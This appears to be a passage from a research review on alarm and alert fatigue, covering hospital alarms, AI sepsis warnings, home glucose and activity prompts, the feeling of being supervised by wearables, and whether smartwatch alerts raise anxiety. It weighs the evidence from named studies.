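It is harder to show that the number of alarms causes alarm fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that most people in the field accept the link, but that nobody has established how strong it is and there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure alone caused fatigue, the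 nurses who worked more days should have been more fatigued. Still, 70 nurses are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the most fatigued may have already cut their hours or left.

Disabling an alarm is a bigger step than ignoring it, because an ignored alarm can sound again later, when the nurse may have time or the patient may look worse, while a disabled one stays silent through the next real emergency. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable monitors on hospital wards, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. Staff at some of the hospitals had turned alarms off or avoided using them because earlier experience had shown that nurses couldn't keep up with them.

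The best-known case of harm is a death in 2010, which Drew and colleagues recount. A patient at a prestigious US hospital had several low-heart-rate alarms before his or her heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The federal agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. If the staff really didn't hear the alarms, this looks more like habituation than discounting, since a nurse who discounts an alarm hears it and decides not to go. (People's memories after a death are not very good evidence, of course.)

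Nobody knows how many deaths alarm fatigue causes. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on a questionnaire about alarm fatigue, cites 566 alarm-related deaths in databases kept by the FDA and by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. It attributes them to alarm fatigue, but a death can also be alarm-related because the alarm never sounded or because someone set it wrongly, so the count may include deaths with other causes. It would also omit any deaths that weren't reported.

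### AI warnings of sepsis

If false alarms are the main problem, more accurate software should help, and hospitals have tried this on a large scale with sepsis. Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model did badly in a well-known outside test in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent for admitted patients.

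Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version. This is a real improvement, but most of the flagged patients still didn't have sepsis.

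The figures are much worse if one counts alerts instead of patients. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted true and false alerts both by patient and by prediction for the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Counted by patient, 14.5 percent of alerts were true, or about six false for every true one. Counted by prediction, 4 percent were true, or 24 false for every true one. These are almost exactly the two rates in the example of the nurse and her five-minute check, so whether she should go depends on which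 count she uses: the rate by patient justifies the check and the rate by prediction does not.

The truth for a working nurse is probably somewhere in between. Once she has checked a patient, a second alert half an hour later takes her less than five minutes, and many hospitals mute repeats for a while. But muting can make alerts less accurate. Tuttle and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random case higher than a random non-case (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when they muted alerts for eight hours after each one, probably because an early false alert silenced a later true one. But they tested Epic's general version of the model, while all four of Wong's health systems had tuned theirs on their own patients.

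Neither study recorded what clinicians did with the alerts. In Tuttle's hospitals the model ran silently, so clinicians saw none. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said that sepsis pop-ups were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. The second complaint is about *B*, the benefit of acting, and better accuracy wouldn't fix it. But that complaint is hard to reconcile with Wong's data. Among the cases the model caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Doctors may begin to suspect sepsis well before they order anything, or they may remember the useless alerts better than the useful ones.

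AI warning systems vary in accuracy. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that predict whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours, using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. At thresholds that caught roughly half of these events, the positive predictive value was 17.3 percent for eCART, a machine-learning model, and 6.3 percent for the Epic Deterioration Index. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out on paper, had a value of 9.5 percent, higher than two of the three AI scores. Over whole stays, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients than the paper score and missed only 66 more of those who deteriorated. If people ignore alerts mainly because they discount unreliable ones, nurses should respond to eCART more often, but Edelson and colleagues didn't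 test this.

### Glucose alarms and walking prompts at home

At home, nobody is paid to respond to alerts. For *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?*, Meng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 people with diabetes up to five times between 2017 and 2025, as they moved from finger-prick tests to continuous glucose monitors and, in a few cases, to automated insulin pumps. Twenty-nine completed all five interviews. Of these, 19 began by studying their readings closely, came to rely on the system's conclusions, and ended up mostly responding to alerts. Seven still took some part in interpreting their data, although four of them had only recently started using a monitor. The other three had never given the data much attention.

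Some of the 19 participants in Meng's study said they had tired of the constant stream of numbers, but most still responded to the alerts. This is nearly the reverse of the usual account of alert fatigue. Manzey and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing when it doesn't. Meng's participants became very reliant. One woman said in 2025 that she now opened the app only when the alarm went off.

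Relying on an alarm is safe only if the person notices it. Another woman told the interviewers that she assumed she was fine when she got no reminder. She had severe hearing loss, and the researchers found that her device was at its lowest volume and she had missed many alerts because she couldn't hear them. In 2021 her sister, who could see the readings remotely, had phoned her about a low she hadn't noticed. In a log of alarms and responses, she would appear to be ignoring her alerts.

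Other participants did ignore alerts. One, who seems to have been overloaded, was busy when the system predicted low blood sugar and suggested eating. He later became very dizzy, a small but clear harm from a missed alert. Another was discounting alerts, responding only to the most serious ones because there were too many and they sometimes contradicted each other. An alert about low blood sugar can also be accurate but useless, such as when it sounds again ten minutes after someone has drunk a glass of juice.

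Giving up the device is different from ignoring or silencing its alerts, and may have nothing to do with them. One participant tried a glucose sensor and refused to continue because he disliked having something stuck in his skin for so long. People who turn off an alarm still have their readings, as does a sister or doctor who can see them, but taking off the sensor ends the readings too. Because Meng and colleagues relied on interviews two years apart, they can describe how some people came to ignore or switch off alarms, but not what share of alarms this affected.

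HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, offers a cleaner test of habituation. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults wore an activity tracker for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, and it sent nothing if the person was already walking. Researchers could therefore compare a person's steps after a prompt with the same person's steps without one, in the first week and again in the sixth. *Habit Formation in Wearable Activity Tracker Use Among Older Adults* notes that the suggestions got people to walk more, but the trial team reported that the effect shrank as the weeks went on.

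A suggestion to take a walk can't be a false alarm, so the cry-wolf effect can't explain that decline. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but discounting is also possible, because people may have learned that they didn't much want to walk at 3 p.m.

The same paper left out ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with the app. HeartSteps II, a later trial, lasted a year, and *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analysed only ten of its participants, chosen partly because less than 40 percent of their data was missing. Data can be missing because a battery ran out or because someone stopped wearing the tracker. Still, results from people who keep wearing a device probably make the effects of prompts look longer-lasting than they are.

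### From nurses to patients

Most of the evidence on ignored alerts comes from clinicians, and some of it probably doesn't apply to people at home. The clearest difference is the number of alerts. A nurse may hear nearly 200 in a shift, while about 99.5 percent of the people in the Apple Heart Study got no irregular-pulse alert in four months, so they had none to habituate to. In the Omron study, about three-quarters of the people alerted didn't go to a doctor in response. Habituation might explain this for some of those who had dozens of alerts, but not for those who had only one.

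Alarms are also easier to check in a hospital. A nurse can look at the patient and often knows within seconds whether the alarm is real. Someone whose watch reports an irregular pulse may need to wear an ECG patch for a week, and even that may be inconclusive. The wearer is in much the same position as the students in Manzey's first experiment, who had nothing to check the alarm against and often ignored it. Glucose monitor alerts are easier to check, because a finger-prick test takes a minute.

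Alarms also affect nurses and patients differently. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's paid time, and a colleague may catch a real one she misses. For a patient, a false alarm can mean interrupted sleep or a day off work for a clinic appointment, and often nobody else is listening for the alarm. The patient also knows how she feels, which the nurse doesn't. This helps with low blood sugar if she usually notices the symptoms, but with silent AF, feeling well can persuade her to ignore a correct alert.

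## When does being monitored feel like being supervised?

Monitoring feels like supervision when people take a reading as a judgement of their behaviour instead of as information they can use. This is more likely when someone else can see the readings and act on them, and when it is difficult to refuse monitoring. But some people feel supervised by a watch even when they share its data with nobody, and others feel safer because a doctor or relative can see their data.

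### A watch with nobody behind it

In *It's like a toxic relationship*, Humphreys, Jensen and Gluchowski (2026) interviewed 11 people who had worn an activity tracker almost constantly for at least three months. One dreaded being "told off" by the sleep score after a bad night. On nights when this person had forgotten to put the watch on, lying awake was almost a relief.

Scores can make monitoring feel like supervision because they grade the wearer. A sleep score of 62 out of 100 looks like a poor exam mark, while a pulse of 62 simply describes the heart. Another interviewee described feeling well rested and then seeing a sleep score of 62.

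A daily target adds a deadline to being monitored. One wearer compared an unmet goal to a deadline flashing on the wrist, but said that meeting the goal felt very good. The Star's *Data overload*, a newspaper feature from April 2026, describes a 46-year-old woman pacing her dark living room near midnight because her watch showed her a few calories short of her target. Streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has met a target, give the wearer more to lose by missing a day. Someone with a 200-day streak who spends a day in bed with flu loses the whole count, even though the missed day makes no difference to their fitness.

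Reminders can come across as accusations of neglect. A prompt to stand up suggests that the wearer has been sitting too long, which may be true but doesn't help someone stuck in a meeting. The woman in The Star's feature has a family history of diabetes and heart problems, and she hears each prompt as urgent. She fears she will become weak and sick if she doesn't keep up. When she forgets the watch, she feels as if the CCTV is missing and she can get away with a "crime".

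Interviewees in the tracker study mentioned guilt mainly over low step counts, but they felt something closer to fear at the idea of taking the watch off for good. One said the data caused anxiety but going without it was frightening too, and another felt that steps taken without the watch didn't count.

Two of the 11 people sometimes took the watch off to avoid a bad reading, one before late nights and the other to protect an average heart rate. This worsens both the data and the wearer's mood. If someone removes the watch on bad nights, the software calculates their personal baseline from good ones, so the normal range is too narrow and later bad nights are more likely to set off an alert.

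It's hard to say how much of this strain comes from the watch. Several interviewees described themselves as goal-driven, and one pointed out that someone else could get the same data and do nothing with it. The numbers also helped some of them. One runner, who tended to be self-critical, would look at their speed, hardly believe it, and feel stronger.

### People who feel safer

People with a diagnosed illness often have a more specific reason to want a monitor. For *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, Rush, Seaton and colleagues (2026) held six focus groups with 30 AF patients in western Canada. The patients' average age was 73, and about two-thirds used a wearable or other heart tracker.

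Many of the patients with atrial fibrillation (AF) found the monitor reassuring. One woke up most mornings feeling as if they were in AF, took a reading that usually showed a normal rhythm, and got on with the day. Another, who lived in fear of a stroke and knew that AF can occur without symptoms, got peace of mind from being able to check. A third said that having their own diagnostic tool was empowering after years of being left uninformed. The monitor restored some of the control these patients had lost to an unpredictable illness.

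Whether monitoring feels like supervision probably also depends on the kind of reading. A readiness score can feel more like a grade because it rates the user's whole day, including choices such as drinking wine the night before, whereas a check for atrial fibrillation reports only the heart's rhythm.

But patients can feel safe when they aren't. One patient with severe symptoms would look at the watch and decide to wait a few more hours, and never went to an emergency department. That may have spared the patient some unnecessary trips, but a normal heart rhythm doesn't rule out other emergencies, including a heart attack.

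Other patients felt better with less monitoring. One had become a bit obsessive about data without knowing how to interpret it, and now checks only blood pressure, occasionally. Another thought the stress of obsessing over AF might bring on an episode, so she stuck to the tests her doctor ordered. Rush and colleagues describe both groups as trying to live a normal life. All of them could choose how much to monitor, which many monitored people can't.

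### When other people see the data

Sharing data lets someone else respond to it, like the sister in Meng's diabetes interviews who phoned about a missed low. That can be very welcome. But Fiona Yassin, a family psychotherapist quoted by The Star, said that shared sleep data has led to distrust in some families. Parents see that a teenager was awake when they think he should have been asleep, and they become suspicious.

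The sister was responding to a danger, and the parents to a possible breach of the rules. A teenager's glucose readings can make the two hard to separate. A high reading at 11 p.m. means she may need insulin, but it also suggests that she ate something at the party. Her parents can help with her diabetes by texting "Do you need to correct?", but "What did you eat?" may feel like an interrogation to her, even if they only want to work out the dose.

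An older man with motion sensors in his hallway may be glad that his daughter would notice if he fell and still resent explaining why he got up four times in the night. Pills with ingestible sensors monitor behavior by design, since they let a clinician see whether a patient has swallowed a dose. But the sensor can't show whether a patient who missed a dose forgot, had side effects or decided to stop.

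Clinicians can also supervise too little. Some of the Canadian AF patients had doctors who asked them to email heart recordings, while others had doctors who showed no interest. Because of this lack of interest, one patient decided not to pay to connect a device to the internet.

Employers and insurers have their own interests. An insurer that offers a discount for sharing step counts may want its customers to be healthy, but it also wants to know which ones will be expensive to insure.

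### Three accounts of being watched

The philosopher Michel Foucault's *Discipline & Punish* (1995; first published in French in 1975) contains the best-known account of how surveillance changes people. It discusses the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the 18th century. Guards in a central tower can see into every cell, but blinds prevent the prisoners from seeing the guards. A prisoner never knows when he is being watched, so he has to behave as if he always is. Eventually he polices himself, whether or not anyone is in the tower.

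On Foucault's account, the possibility of being observed is enough to change a person's behaviour. A clinic that opened a patient's data once a month would affect her about as much as one that looked every hour, provided she didn't know when it looked. Foucault also thought it made little difference who was watching or why.

The remark about CCTV fits this well, since the woman behaves differently when nobody is looking. But Bentham's Panopticon depends on the prisoner being seen without being able to see, whereas the wearer of a private watch sees everything and may be the only one who does. Foucault might answer that the prisoner ends up acting as both guard and inmate, and that the wearer does so from the start. He would have more trouble explaining the AF patients, many of whom felt freer when monitored. He was also writing about power, not stress, and someone who has thoroughly absorbed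 the rules may police himself without feeling any strain.

The sociologist Deborah Lupton pays more attention to how the monitoring began. Lupton, in *The diverse domains of quantified selves*, distinguishes five modes of self-tracking:

- Private: people track themselves for their own purposes.
- Communal: they share the data with other people who track themselves.
- Pushed: someone else encourages them to start, perhaps with a reward.
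- Imposed: they have little real choice.
- Exploited: others use the data for their own benefit.

The same watch can be used in several of these modes. A woman buys it to train for a race, her employer's wellness scheme then offers her £100 a year to share her steps, and two years later the scheme charges £100 to anyone who doesn't share. The amount is the same, but it has changed from a reward to a penalty, and her tracking has moved from pushed towards imposed. Lupton's modes classify tracking and aren't a theory of stress, but they suggest that strain should increase as choice disappears. They don't explain why someone would feel told off by a watch she bought for herself.

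Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, offers an explanation. It places motives on a scale, and *Heterogeneity among exercise participants* describes that scale for exercise. People at one end exercise for rewards or to avoid punishment. The next group exercises to avoid guilt or anxiety, the next because they value the benefits, and the next because exercise is part of who they are. People at the other end enjoy exercise for its own sake. The theory calls motives near the enjoyment end autonomous and those near the punishment end controlled.

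The woman pacing at midnight chose her watch freely, but she seems to be walking mainly out of fear and guilt. So a person can be controlled, in the theory's sense, without pressure from anyone else. The theory predicts that the same device will help some people and strain others, and *Technology use and health behavior among patients with diabetes* cites a study that found this for digital health technology. The theory also predicts that monitoring will feel better if people have a choice and a reason that makes sense to them. *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing* lists both among the ways to support autonomy.

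Of the three accounts, self-determination theory best fits the mixture of relief and strain in the interviews. But part of that fit comes too easily, because the theory lets us explain either outcome afterward by saying that the watch did or didn't support the wearer's autonomy. A proper test would measure people's motives before they got the device and then see who felt strained.

### How much stress comes from monitoring at work

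Researchers have measured the link between monitoring and stress mostly in workers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 21 studies that compared stress in monitored and unmonitored groups, with 3,467 people in total. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found a correlation of 0.11 across 34 samples with 8,194 people.

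These effects are small. If monitoring and stress were unrelated, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one half the time. If the groups are equal in size and stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 raises this to about 56 percent, and 0.19 to about 61 percent. Most of the variation in stress comes from other things. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect may matter to people who are monitored for hours a day over many years.

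Their result also depends heavily on the setting, with a correlation of 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories. The laboratory figure may be too low, because being watched for a few minutes while putting wooden pegs in a box doesn't affect anyone's career. The workplace figure may overstate the effect of monitoring, since many of the field studies come from call centres, where the work is closely standardised and might be stressful even without monitoring.

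The effect is probably weaker in health care. Employers mostly monitor for their own benefit, and a worker can lose a bonus or a job over a bad result, whereas patients usually hope to benefit from being monitored. Unlike an unmonitored worker, an AF patient without a monitor may already lie awake wondering whether a stroke is coming. If the monitor relieves more of that worry than it creates, the correlation between monitoring and stress could even be negative.

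Other differences suggest a stronger effect. Workers go home, but a patient may wear a sensor all night. Ravid and colleagues consider monitoring thoughts, feelings and physiology the most invasive kind, and few of the studies they found had examined it. These findings probably transfer best to workplace wellness schemes because the employer is still involved, although the data is about health and a low step count doesn't normally lead to discipline.

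### Who is watching, and what they can do

The private watch shows that surveillance stress doesn't require an outside observer, but observers do seem to add to it. In *Digitalisation in Craft Enterprises*, an interview study of small trade businesses, more than half of the employees described stress from surveillance by their employer and customers, through tools such as GPS trackers in work vehicles. Pressure from the employer seemed stronger than pressure from customers. Managers thought the records helped staff, who could use them to justify a bill to a suspicious customer. They may well have been right, but the employees were thinking about being compared with faster colleagues.

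How an observer uses the data might matter more than who the observer is. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) describes a worker who accepted having her calls monitored for training and liability but strongly objected to cameras and keyloggers, which record every keystroke. She eventually left a job because of surveillance. Her temperament can't explain the contrast, since the same person was judging each kind of monitoring.

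The pooled data gives less support than expected to the idea that consequences drive stress. If they did, monitoring to judge performance should be more stressful than monitoring with no stated purpose. Ravid and colleagues found no real difference, with correlations with stress of 0.15 for monitoring to judge performance and 0.19 for monitoring with no stated purpose. Perhaps workers who are given no reason assume the worst. The correlation for safety or administrative monitoring was 0.16, but it came from only four studies, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.37. None of the pooled studies measured stress from monitoring meant to help workers develop, which would be the closest match to a doctor helping a patient.

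Feedback may be another source of pressure. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback and about zero when it didn't. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference may have little to do with feedback. If feedback is the cause, the result is worrying for watches, which give feedback all day.

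### Saying no, and knowing why

People feel better about monitoring they can control. Ravid and colleagues found that workers with more control over how and when their employer monitored them had better attitudes overall (a correlation of 0.24), thought the monitoring fairer (0.26) and felt it invaded their privacy somewhat less (−0.15). The paper doesn't give a matching figure for stress. If control makes people feel better treated, it probably also makes them less stressed, but the evidence for this is indirect.

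A right to refuse is worth less if using it has bad consequences. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes a system that monitors office workers with a camera and eye tracker and lets them pause it. The paper argues that a pause control is especially important at work, because employees depend on their employer and may not feel free to withhold consent. Yet if a manager can see the gaps, the manager can learn something from a pause at 3 p.m. Similarly, the older man may be able to refuse the hallway sensors only by worrying his daughter or giving up living alone. Several of the tracker wearers could have taken their watch off at any time but found that they couldn't bring themselves to do it.

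People also want to know how a system reaches its conclusions, particularly when it uses AI to infer how they feel. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 102 people about software that infers mood and behaviour from phones, wearables, faces and voices. The interviewees included 20 patients aged 12 to 17, with conditions such as autism, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and 20 of their caregivers. The others were clinicians, developers and scholars of ethics, law and policy.

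The teenagers worried that software would misjudge them. One didn't want a temporary sadness to become "a thing", and another imagined the software suggesting depression after five bad minutes. A third worried that a system that looks for changes in routine might not detect a problem, because this teenager keeps working through a to-do list even on terrible days. A patient who disagrees with a human observer can at least ask what the observer saw, but a developer said that when a model fails, nobody can inspect it to find out why.

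These were mostly opinions about how clinics might use such software, so we can't learn from them how stressful it is to live with. The teenagers were also recruited through a related study testing such tools, and families who dislike the idea may have avoided that study.

Explanations might not always reduce the strain. Ravid and colleagues found that workers were more satisfied when employers were open about their monitoring (0.38), but felt hardly any less invaded (−0.08), and only two studies had tested openness against stress. Openness in those studies meant telling workers about the monitoring, which is different from explaining how an algorithm calculated a score from their heart data. The tracker interviews suggest that a score can carry more authority when wearers don't know how it is calculated. One wearer trusted the watch over their own feelings because it took account of variables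 a person might not know about. The score might have been easier to dismiss if the wearer had seen that, say, a late dinner and a warm bedroom explained most of it.

### What interviews can't count

We can't tell from these interviews how many monitored people feel supervised. Humphreys and colleagues recruited only current wearers, so they missed anyone who had already given up, perhaps because of the strain. The AF patients all came from specialist clinics and had agreed to spend 90 minutes on a call about technology. People who hate their devices, or never think about them, were probably less likely to sign up. In the craft businesses, "more than half" of the employees refers only to those interviewed.

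Small samples can miss even common experiences. If a researcher picked 11 wearers at random and none of them felt told off by a score, the share among all wearers could be as high as 24 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). Interviewers often continue until they reach saturation, the point where new interviews stop producing new ideas. Humphreys and colleagues were satisfied after three interviews added nothing new. But if one wearer in ten has a given experience, the chance that none of three random wearers has it is 0.9³, or 73 percent.

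Interview questions can also shape the answers. The tracker interviewers were studying inner conflict and prompted people for examples of it. One wearer said they hadn't noticed being "kind of obsessive" about the feedback until the interviewer raised the idea of taking the watch off. The interview may have revealed a real dependence or led the wearer to worry about an ordinary habit.

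## Do monitors and their alerts make people more anxious?

Monitors and their alerts probably don't make most people much more anxious. Studies using a standard anxiety questionnaire have found little sign of an increase, but they were small, and most couldn't tell whether their results were due to the monitor or to the kind of person who wears one. Alerts frighten some people, at least for a while. Lasting trouble seems most likely in people who already worry about their heart or their sleep, because a monitor lets them check as often as they like.

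### How checking can feed worry

Checking a heart rate monitor can make a healthy person more anxious. Suppose a man on his sofa sees that his watch puts his pulse at 96. He worries about why it is so high and starts to feel his heart beating. The worry speeds up his heart, so when he looks again his pulse is 104, which he takes as proof that the first number meant something. He can repeat this cycle several times in ten minutes.

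People with atrial fibrillation (AF) are especially exposed to this anxiety. Liliequist, Ljótsson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life* that palpitations and shortness of breath can come from AF or from anxiety, so a patient who watches for symptoms of one may well find symptoms of the other. Anxiety and attention to the body also seem to increase each other, as researchers writing in Scroll.in report from their own study during the Covid pandemic. That study looked at attention in general, so it doesn't show how much a watch adds to anxiety.

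The loop should be stronger for some measures than for others. Worry raises the pulse and keeps people awake, so it can worsen a heart-rate reading or a sleep score. It doesn't usually turn a normal rhythm into AF on an ECG, although patients often name stress as a trigger for their symptoms. A worried person with a normal rhythm should therefore get mostly normal ECGs. A normal ECG ends the loop for some people, like the Canadian patient who took a reading most mornings and then got on with the day, but for others the relief wears off and they take another.

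Rosman, Gehi and Lampert (2020) described an extreme example in *When smartwatches contribute to health anxiety in patients with atrial fibrillation*. According to Digital Trends, their patient, a 70-year-old woman with AF, recorded 916 ECGs on her watch in a year. She made 12 visits to clinics and emergency departments and many phone calls. None of the watch data changed her treatment, and she was eventually diagnosed with health anxiety.

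Recording that often produces many unclear results. At the error rates that Stump and colleagues cite for five devices, the software would be unable to classify between 156 and 238 of 916 recordings, and each unclear result is a reason to record again.

Better software wouldn't help everyone, though. Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh (2023), in *The electrocardiogram on the wrist*, describe a 27-year-old man with no known illness who had pain in the left side of his chest. He read too much into his watch's ECGs, which were unremarkable, then panicked and ended up in an emergency consultation.

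Case reports like these show that the loop can happen, but not how often it does or what these two people would have done without a watch. The woman might have counted her pulse by hand and phoned the clinic just as often.

### Experiments with false sleep scores

An experiment can show cause and effect because the researcher decides at random who gets the bad news. Telling healthy people that they have a heart condition would be hard to justify, but telling them that they slept badly is a much less serious deception.

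In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (2014), Christina Draganich and Kristi Erdal pretended to measure how college students had slept the night before and gave them invented results. Students who were told they had slept badly did worse on a demanding test of mental addition. Their own ratings of their sleep didn't predict their scores.

Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) similarly gave people with insomnia sham feedback that supposedly came from a wrist-worn motion sensor. According to Robson, Ellis and Elder's summary in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (2022), people who got negative feedback rated their daytime functioning worse, and felt sleepier and more tired, than people who got positive feedback. Some of that gap may come from good news making people feel better, but either way, a wrong sleep score can change how someone feels that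 day.

Robson and colleagues measured anxiety, which neither of the previous results covers. They asked 54 self-described good sleepers to put away any sleep trackers and keep a diary, and told them that an algorithm would turn the diaries into a personal sleep score. A week later, the researchers gave participants made-up scores. Some received a green message with a smiling face and a score of 92 out of 100, while others received a red message with an unhappy face and a score of 22.

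The bad score had no detectable effect. Both groups slept slightly longer the following week, and their reports of racing thoughts at bedtime hardly changed. Participants also rated their anxiety each morning, and these ratings fell very slightly in the group given the bad score and rose very slightly in the group given the good one.

Participants in the study by Robson and colleagues averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire, on which anything above 5 usually counts as poor sleep. Their average on a general anxiety questionnaire was in the mild range. The researchers suggest that healthy sleepers may have a buffer against bad news about their sleep, but sleeping well wouldn't explain any buffer these participants had.

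A simpler explanation is that one emailed score isn't very threatening. Someone who has just recorded seven and a half hours of sleep a night may not believe a score of 22, and the researchers couldn't tell how long anyone looked at it. People who wear a tracker get a score every morning, often from a device they trust and bought to help them sleep better. With 46 people in the final analysis, the study could also have missed a small effect.

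### Is orthosomnia real?

Kelly Baron and colleagues coined "orthosomnia" in 2017 for a pursuit of perfect sleep data that seems to make sleep worse. They called it "a perfectionistic quest for the ideal sleep" (quoted in Robson and colleagues). It is not a recognised diagnosis. The original paper described three patients who had already sought help for their sleep, so it can't establish how common orthosomnia is.

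The idea does fit with what psychologists think about insomnia. *Association Between Sleep, Beliefs About Sleep, and Executive Functioning* outlines Allison Harvey's cognitive model of insomnia, in which worry about sleep and its consequences puts the body on alert. The person then starts watching for signs of a bad night, for example by looking at the clock, and the watching makes it harder to sleep. Robson and colleagues cite an experiment in which monitoring a clock made even healthy sleepers worry more before bed and report more disturbed sleep.

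Most people see their sleep tracker's score in the morning, so unlike a clock checked during the night, it can't keep them awake as they look at it. A bad score can cause insomnia only if the person is still thinking about it the next night, which seems likely for someone determined to improve it. Robson and colleagues didn't recruit people who were trying to improve their scores, so their experiment provides little evidence about orthosomnia.

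How a device presents its numbers could also matter. The protocol for *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, a randomised trial, notes that some trackers compare users with the general population, with little guidance on what the comparison means. A man who sleeps six and a half hours and feels fine may learn from his watch that most people his age sleep longer.

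Orthosomnia is a plausible description of some patients. Establishing it would require a trial that randomly gave people with insomnia, or perfectionists, the same tracker with its nightly score either shown or hidden, and followed them for months.

### Pulsewatch

Pulsewatch, a trial at the University of Massachusetts, came close to that kind of test for heart monitoring. It enrolled 120 people aged 50 or over who had survived a stroke or a transient ischemic attack (a brief blockage that causes stroke symptoms). The researchers first randomly assigned participants, in a 3:1 ratio, to a smartwatch and an ECG patch or to the patch alone (Mensah Otabil, Dai and colleagues, 2023, *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients*). After 14 days they randomised everyone again, half to a watch for another 30 days and half to no device.

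Participants filled in the GAD-7, a widely used anxiety questionnaire, at the start and at each follow-up. It has seven questions about the previous two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 5 suggests mild anxiety, 10 moderate and 15 severe.

Comparing the watch group with the patch group would show whether adding a watch makes people more anxious, but the three analyses below compare watch wearers only with each other. These comparisons aren't randomised, even though the trial was, because chance assignment didn't determine who got a false alert or had a low income.

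Even the randomised comparison couldn't show the effect of monitoring itself, because the control group also wore a heart monitor. The trial was also small. A trial with about 90 people in one group and 30 in the other has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is around two and a half points on the GAD-7. It would probably miss a difference of one point.

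*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) is the analysis most relevant to alerts. When the watch detected possible atrial fibrillation (AF), it prompted the wearer to hold still for another minute, and if it still detected AF, it reported an abnormality. Over two weeks, ten people got between one and 13 false alerts each, and 70 got no alerts.

People who got false alerts did not become more anxious. Their GAD-7 scores changed by 1.1 points less than the scores of people without alerts, with a margin of error from 3.6 less to 1.4 more. That makes a large average increase unlikely, but ten people is a very small sample.

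Other measures did get worse. People with false alerts rated their physical health 7.5 points lower relative to the others, on a scale where the standard deviation in the general population is about 10. They also lost confidence in managing their symptoms. Nearly all of the decline in physical health was in the five people who had more than two alerts, whose score fell by 14 points. The score barely changed for the five with one or two alerts.

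Tran and colleagues see a dose-response relationship, in which more false alerts do more harm. That is possible, but 14 points is a large drop in someone's sense of physical health for a few watch messages to cause in two weeks, especially if the messages didn't make that person anxious. The researchers also offer another explanation. About a third of the false alerts came from real irregularities other than AF, such as premature beats, which some people can feel. Someone with many premature beats might get more alerts and also feel less well, without the alerts being the cause. The analysis did not adjust for other differences between the groups because there were too few people.

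Naeem, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Income in Relation to Psychosocial Factors Among Stroke Survivors using Smartwatches*, compared 33 watch wearers whose household incomes were below $50,000 a year with 62 whose incomes were higher. Before wearing the watch, 54.5 percent of the lower-income group had at least mild anxiety, compared with 18.3 percent of the higher-income group. Over 44 days, the lower-income group scored 2.75 points higher on the GAD-7, and the researchers concluded that people with low incomes had increased anxiety. Their anxiety analysis adjusted for kidney disease and statin use but not for anxiety at the start, so the watch may have had no effect on either group.

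Mensah Otabil and colleagues found no significant difference in anxiety between 24 participants who had already owned a smartwatch and 72 who hadn't. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a 70-year-old who has never worn a smartwatch to find its messages alarming.

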